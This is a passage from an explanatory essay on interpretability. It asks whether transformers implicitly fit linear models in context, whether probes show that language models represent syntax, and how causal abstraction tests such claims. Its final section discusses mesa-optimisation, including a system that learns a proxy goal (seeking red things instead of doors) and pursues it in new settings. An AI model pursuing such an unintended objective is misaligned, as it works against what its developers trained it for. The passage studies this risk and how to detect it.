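The network computes $Wa' = (3, 7)$ with the prompt and gets the same result, $(W + \Delta W)\,a = (3, 7)$, with the changed weights and no prompt.

Dherin and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may be why language models can learn in context. The identity can't show that, because it holds for any $a'$. Some rank-one change reproduces the prompt's effect whether the prompt is a set of regression examples or a page of nonsense, even if the network has random weights.

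The change also depends on the query, because $a$ and $a'$ do. Suppose that for another query, attention gives $(0,1)$ without the prompt and $(0,2)$ with it. The correct result is $W(0,2) = (4,8)$. But the $\Delta W$ from the first query has no effect on $(0,1)$, so the changed weights give $(2,4)$. A fitted linear model is useful because the same weights work for every query. Here each query needs a new $\Delta W$, which we can calculate only after running the attention layer on the full prompt.

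Dherin and colleagues go on to describe the prompt's effect as a kind of gradient descent. If we add the prompt's tokens one at a time, $\Delta W$ changes a little with each, and they show that each change is a gradient step on the loss

$$L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is, apart from its sign and a scaling factor, the change itself. Any sequence of matrices can be written as gradient steps in this way, since we get to choose the loss after seeing the step. As with the loss that fits Dai and colleagues' meta-gradients, the gradient doesn't depend on the current weights, so nothing in it measures how well they fit the examples.

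The identity doesn't identify the algorithm that produces $a'$, and their experiments don't either. They trained a single block on linear regression prompts and found that its error was almost the same with the prompt as with the changed weights, which the identity guarantees apart from rounding. They also found that the changes get smaller as more examples are added. This happens when gradient descent converges, but it also happens with a running average of the examples. The identity is still useful because it lets researchers describe the effect of a prompt in the same terms as fine-tuning.

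### Regression with written numbers

The closest comparison with the regression experiments gives a text model numerical examples written as text. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) describes large language models as capable regressors when prompted with such examples, although nobody trained them for it. The paper leaves open whether text models use gradient descent to do this. It also cites a study of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, in which Llama 2 and GPT-4 did only about as well as nearest-neighbour methods. So a text model could also do well on numerical prompts by looking up similar examples.

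A query far from the examples separates these possibilities. Given $1 \to 2.1$ and $2 \to 3.9$, least squares predicts 19.8 for an input of 10, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 predicts 16.5, and copying the nearest example gives 3.9. An answer near 20 would rule out copying, but it wouldn't show that the model fitted a weight in its hidden states, because a text model was also trained on text about straight lines and arithmetic. It might multiply by two because the outputs are roughly double the inputs, or write out the calculation if the prompt allows that.

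Akyürek and colleagues decoded the least-squares weights from the hidden states of small transformers trained on regression. None of the text-model experiments described here included this test. They compared outputs, attention patterns and the effects of fine-tuning, or moved whole task vectors from one prompt to another. The evidence that text models fit an implicit linear model is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the small transformers do. Interventions on text models better support task vectors and induction heads, neither of which requires fitting a linear model.

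## What would make these findings explanations of behaviour?

If a model writes "The keys to the cabinet rust", a parse tree in its hidden states helps to explain the verb only if a different tree would have led to a different verb. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take this standard from the philosophy of science, where explaining an outcome means finding what made the difference to it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* uses "explain" in the statistical sense of accounting for variation, mostly between models, when it concludes that probing fails to explain grammatical performance.

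### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we can study any information-processing system at three levels. Take a cash register. At the computational level, we describe the problem it solves, which is addition, and can deduce that the order of the items won't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, we describe how it represents numbers and the steps by which it adds them. At the implementation level, we describe the gears or circuits that carry out those steps. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply this scheme to language models, and we can sort the evidence about trees and linear models in the same way:

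| Level | Evidence about grammar | Evidence about regression |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem, and what ideal answer? | Accuracy on minimal pairs | Predictions that match least squares or ridge regression |
| Algorithmic: what representations and steps? | Decoded trees, and edits that move a word into another clause | Progress from layer to layer that resembles Newton's method |
| Implementation: which parts of the network? | Units that respond to agreement errors | Trained matrices that match a gradient step |

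The boundaries between levels of analysis are loose. Ku and colleagues list the geometry of hidden states under implementation, so a structural probe's matrix would belong there. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) uses syntax trees and parsing as an example of the algorithmic level. Both placements are reasonable, because the matrix shows where the tree is in the hidden states, and the tree is supposed to be part of a procedure.

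The algorithmic level also has little content until somebody interprets the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without an interpretation, we could only say that a network's representations are its vectors and its algorithm is its layer-by-layer arithmetic. That description fits every network and doesn't help to explain "rust".

Some behaviour has a good explanation at the computational level alone. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Training to predict text should make a model better at producing common answers, and 30 is presumably more common in text than 29. This explanation didn't require examining the hidden states. Similarly, noise in the training prompts explains why a transformer's regression weights shrink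 towards zero, whatever steps it uses to compute them. But neither explanation identifies anything inside the network that we could change to get a different answer.

Models may have no useful description at the algorithmic level. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes this seriously, although she finds it compelling that current models do represent linguistic properties. She argues that we need to say what would count as a representation before we can settle the matter.

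### Information, use and error

Machine learning researchers often call any hidden state a "representation". Philosophers usually reserve the word for something that helps to explain what a system does. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, for example, internal states correlate with something or correspond to it, and the system's algorithms draw on this relation to perform a task. Harding turns ideas like these into three conditions, each with a test:

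- The hidden states carry information about the property. A probe should be able to read it from them on new inputs.
- The model uses that information for the task. If we edit a hidden state so that the property becomes harder to read, and leave the rest alone, the output should get worse in the way we would expect.
- The hidden states can be wrong about the property. If we take an input that the model gets wrong and correct the property in its hidden state, the output should improve.

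Removing information from a model is evidence that the model uses it only if the output changes in the way we would expect. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should move these towards 50% each. If the model instead gives 99% to "was", its output may be worse, but the edit must have disturbed something other than number.

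Leaving the rest alone is harder. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT prefers "waves" to "wave". An edit that removes number might also scramble a parse held in the same vector, and then we couldn't tell which loss had changed the verb. Harding therefore requires that probes for every other property $Y$ give nearly the same output before and after the edit:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\Vert\, g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

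Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a(h)$ the edited state, $g_Y$ the probe, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the KL divergence between the probe's two predictions. Nobody can check every property. Harding treats the condition as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees, and suggests checking the properties that appear in plausible rival explanations.

Harding illustrates the third condition with an imagined error. A version of BERT trained to judge grammar rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and somebody suggests that this is because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would shift the hidden state towards "noun" and see whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence. If it doesn't, a mistake about "waltzes" in that hidden state didn't cause the rejection.

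Millière uses the same conditions and concludes that intervention studies provide preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features. He describes an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) on an LSTM that sometimes chose the wrong verb form. They shifted its hidden states until a probe's reading moved slightly closer to the correct grammatical number, and the model's accuracy improved. This is evidence about singular and plural, which a model could track without a parse tree. Among studies of syntactic structure, the edits to BERT's representations of relative clauses come closest to meeting all three conditions, although the evidence that they corrected errors is weaker than the evidence that they caused them.

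The implicit linear model passes the first test in small transformers trained on regression, but the main experiments didn't include the other two. The third test would be especially useful for transformers whose predictions stop rising at 30 when the examples follow $f(x) = 9x$. If a probe recovers a weight of 9, the network has the right linear model and the error arises later. If the weight is wrong, correcting it should fix the prediction.

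*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's condition on misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because that makes claims about representation less general. On Harding's definition, a hidden state could represent a clause boundary when a model chooses a verb but not when it answers a question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has similar conditions on information and use but calls the misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes. Whichever definition is right, testing for misrepresentation is worthwhile when explaining a particular mistake.

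### Whose categories?

A probe can only output the categories it was trained on. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that the claim that models represent linguistic structure is trivially true on some readings and trivially false on others. If "represents a tree" means that some function can extract a tree from the hidden states, almost any network that preserves the sentence qualifies. If it means that the network stores symbols joined by links, as a parsing program does, no ordinary transformer qualifies. The claim is interesting only on a reading between these, which Buder-Gröndahl thinks is hard to find.

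One response is to extract structure without a linguist's labels. In perturbed masking, researchers mask different words, measure how this affects the model's predictions for the others, and build a tree from the strongest effects. Millière reports that Wu and colleagues (2020) recovered dependency trees this way with high accuracy. The trees also helped on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, even where they differed from those of human-designed parsers. In *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl compared such trees from BERT with Universal Dependencies and found several major discrepancies that match nothing in linguistic theory. So BERT's groupings seem to only partly overlap with linguists' groupings.

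Interventions provide a better reply, because a category that exists only in the analyst's scheme shouldn't help to predict how edits change the output. Geiger and colleagues make the requirement precise with causal abstraction. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ a simple model that is supposed to describe it. For every permitted edit $i$ to the network,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

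The map $\omega$ translates the edit into the simple model's terms, and $\tau$ translates the resulting state. If $H$ is the linear model that a transformer is said to fit, editing the weights encoded in the transformer's hidden states must change its prediction in the same way as making that edit in $H$ changes the output of $H$, for all weights and queries.

This doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because the analyst still chooses the maps. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that takes four bits. In one description, it compares the first two bits, compares the last two, and outputs 1 if the comparisons agree. In a second, it compares the first two bits, separately computes the final answer from all four, and outputs that answer. For the input 0, 1, 1, 1, the intermediate values are 0 and 1 in the first description, and 0 and 0 in the second. Each description translates exactly into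 the other, including the effects of edits, as long as we translate the edits too. Whether the circuit represents a match between the last two bits therefore depends on which variables and edits we allow.

Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules for mapping a description onto a model's internal states allow too many claims about representation, and they suggest approaching the problem through generalisation and prediction. A description is justified if it correctly predicts the model's behaviour under inputs and edits that nobody used to construct it.

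Sometimes that description contains only part of a parse. Millière reports that Marks and colleagues (2024) traced subject-verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M, using features found without a probe. Early layers detect the main subject's number, and other features detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. Information about the number then moves to the end of that phrase, where later layers use it to choose the verb form. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", this would be enough to make "rust" agree with "keys" without a complete tree.

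### Three explanations of one wrong answer

Suppose a model reads "John promised Mary to leave" and wrongly answers that Mary leaves. Its hidden states may not encode the structure that determines who leaves, so it picks the nearest noun. Or they may encode that structure, but the model still picks the nearest noun. Both explanations fit the error, and both predict the correct answer, Mary, for "John told Mary to leave".

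A third possibility is a misrepresentation in Harding's sense. The model may keep track of who leaves but treat "promised" like "told", so its hidden states mark the wrong person.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a new sentence, "John promised Mary in front of Tom to leave," and for two interventions on the original sentence.

| Explanation | Answer for the new sentence | Edit the hidden states to mark John | Block the nearest-noun cue |
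|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing marks who leaves | Tom | No systematic effect | A guess |
| The hidden states mark Mary | Mary | Answer changes to John | Still Mary |
| The hidden states mark John, but the answer follows the nearest noun | Tom | No change, since they already mark John | Answer changes to John |

If the model answers "Tom", it relies on the nearest noun, but we don't know whether it also has the structure. To find out, we could block the nearest-noun cue by finding the attention heads that carry it to the answer and replacing their output with its average over many sentences. Those heads may well have other functions too, though.

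Real models fit the table less neatly. Millière describes a study by Lee and Schuster (2022) of whether GPT-2 picks the right pronoun, such as "himself", after verbs like "told" and "promised". GPT-2 was almost always right for verbs like "told" but at chance for verbs like "promised" when another noun came in between, which Lee and Schuster attribute to the model following the nearest noun. But if the two nouns call for different pronouns, a model that always did this would score close to zero, so GPT-2 must have done it only some of the time. The smallest Qwen3 model seemed to use the information about who leaves in layers well after the one where a probe read it best, so a model may have the structure at one layer but not use it until a later one.

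Linguists draw a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the grammar, and performance, what the speaker does with it. Saying that a model has a competence but doesn't show it can excuse any failure, so the claim has content only if we can say under what conditions the model would show it.

For example, Millière reports that Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that transformers performed below chance on nested sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", and concluded that transformers were fundamentally limited. But the people in the comparison had received training and examples, and the models had not. When Lampinen (2023) put several example sentences in the prompt, the language model Chinchilla did better than the people.

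The same could work for "promised". We could put a few solved sentences in the prompt, then test "told" and a verb missing from the examples, such as "vowed to". A model that already distinguishes the two kinds of verb should get both right. A model that doesn't might switch from choosing the last noun to choosing the first, and start getting "told" wrong.

### A linear model "buried inside"

Public descriptions often present evidence that a computation is possible, or that information can be decoded, as an explanation of what familiar models do. In the MIT announcement of Akyürek and colleagues' work, Zewe writes that massive neural networks can contain smaller linear models "buried inside them". "Can contain" is a fair summary of the theorems, which show that suitable weights exist, but the transformers in the experiments were small rather than massive.

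The article says the linear model is in the transformer's earliest layers and cites the mathematical analysis for this. But in the trained transformer, a probe could read the linear model's weights well only around layer 12.

Akyürek tells Zewe that the idea of smaller models inside large ones "could explain almost all of the learning phenomena" seen in large models, but the paper didn't test that claim. In the same article, Mike Lewis, a researcher at Facebook AI Research who was not involved in the research, refers more cautiously to "the simplified case of linear regression".

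The phrase about a model training "a smaller version of itself" is the most misleading, because the fitted model is only linear, with no layers or attention.

### From regression to mesa-optimisation

A network that trains something inside itself sounds like a safety problem researchers had already described. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that reduce a loss. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

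"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two dangers. A system might run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, or the objective its search pursues, called the mesa-objective, might differ from the one it was trained on. In the paper's example, a program is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek red things instead, and would then navigate skilfully to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors.

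Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour an internal search. Suppose training has $P$ units of effort to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend $f(x)$ units on building a search that contributes $x$ units to whatever situation comes up, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

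Let $P = 100$ and $f(x) = 10x$. With 5 situations, each gets $20 - x$, so it is best to build no search. With 20 situations, each gets $5 + 0.5x$, so it is best to put all the effort into search. The regression experiments fit this argument, since transformers trained on more rules did better on new rules. But a fixed formula for least squares would generalise to new rules just as well, without any search.

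The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. Similarly, predictions that match least squares don't show that a transformer is a mesa-optimiser, since a direct calculation gives the same weights without any search. Even the one-layer linear attention model that matched gradient descent takes only one step, and the squared error doesn't appear in it as a separate quantity, so it is debatable whether the model has an explicitly represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition.

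Even if we count in-context linear regression as optimisation, it is very narrow. The model searches only over weight vectors, to reduce a fixed measure of error on the examples in one prompt. This is far from the case that particularly concerns Hubinger and colleagues, in which an optimiser's objective and search procedure generalise to the real world.

Regression shows a mild version of the mismatch they describe. A transformer trained on noise-free prompts learns to fit the examples closely. On noisy prompts, a close fit no longer gives the best prediction of the next output, which helps explain the transformer's larger errors there. These are only errors in a predicted number, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network pursues any goal beyond the prompt.

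In 2023, the larger group around von Oswald adopted the term "mesa-optimisation" for transformers trained to predict sequences, and concluded that such training can produce an internal optimiser that nobody programmed. Hubinger and colleagues had expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so a minimal form of it may have appeared in simpler networks than they expected. Critics such as Blaine, and Shen and colleagues, doubt that there is good evidence for the gradient-descent account in models trained on text.

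Resolving that dispute would not settle the safety concern, because a text model might fit linear models to its prompts without searching for plans, or the reverse. To show that a model contains a worrying mesa-optimiser, researchers would have to find candidate actions and a score for each in its hidden states, and show that changing the scores changes which action the model takes.
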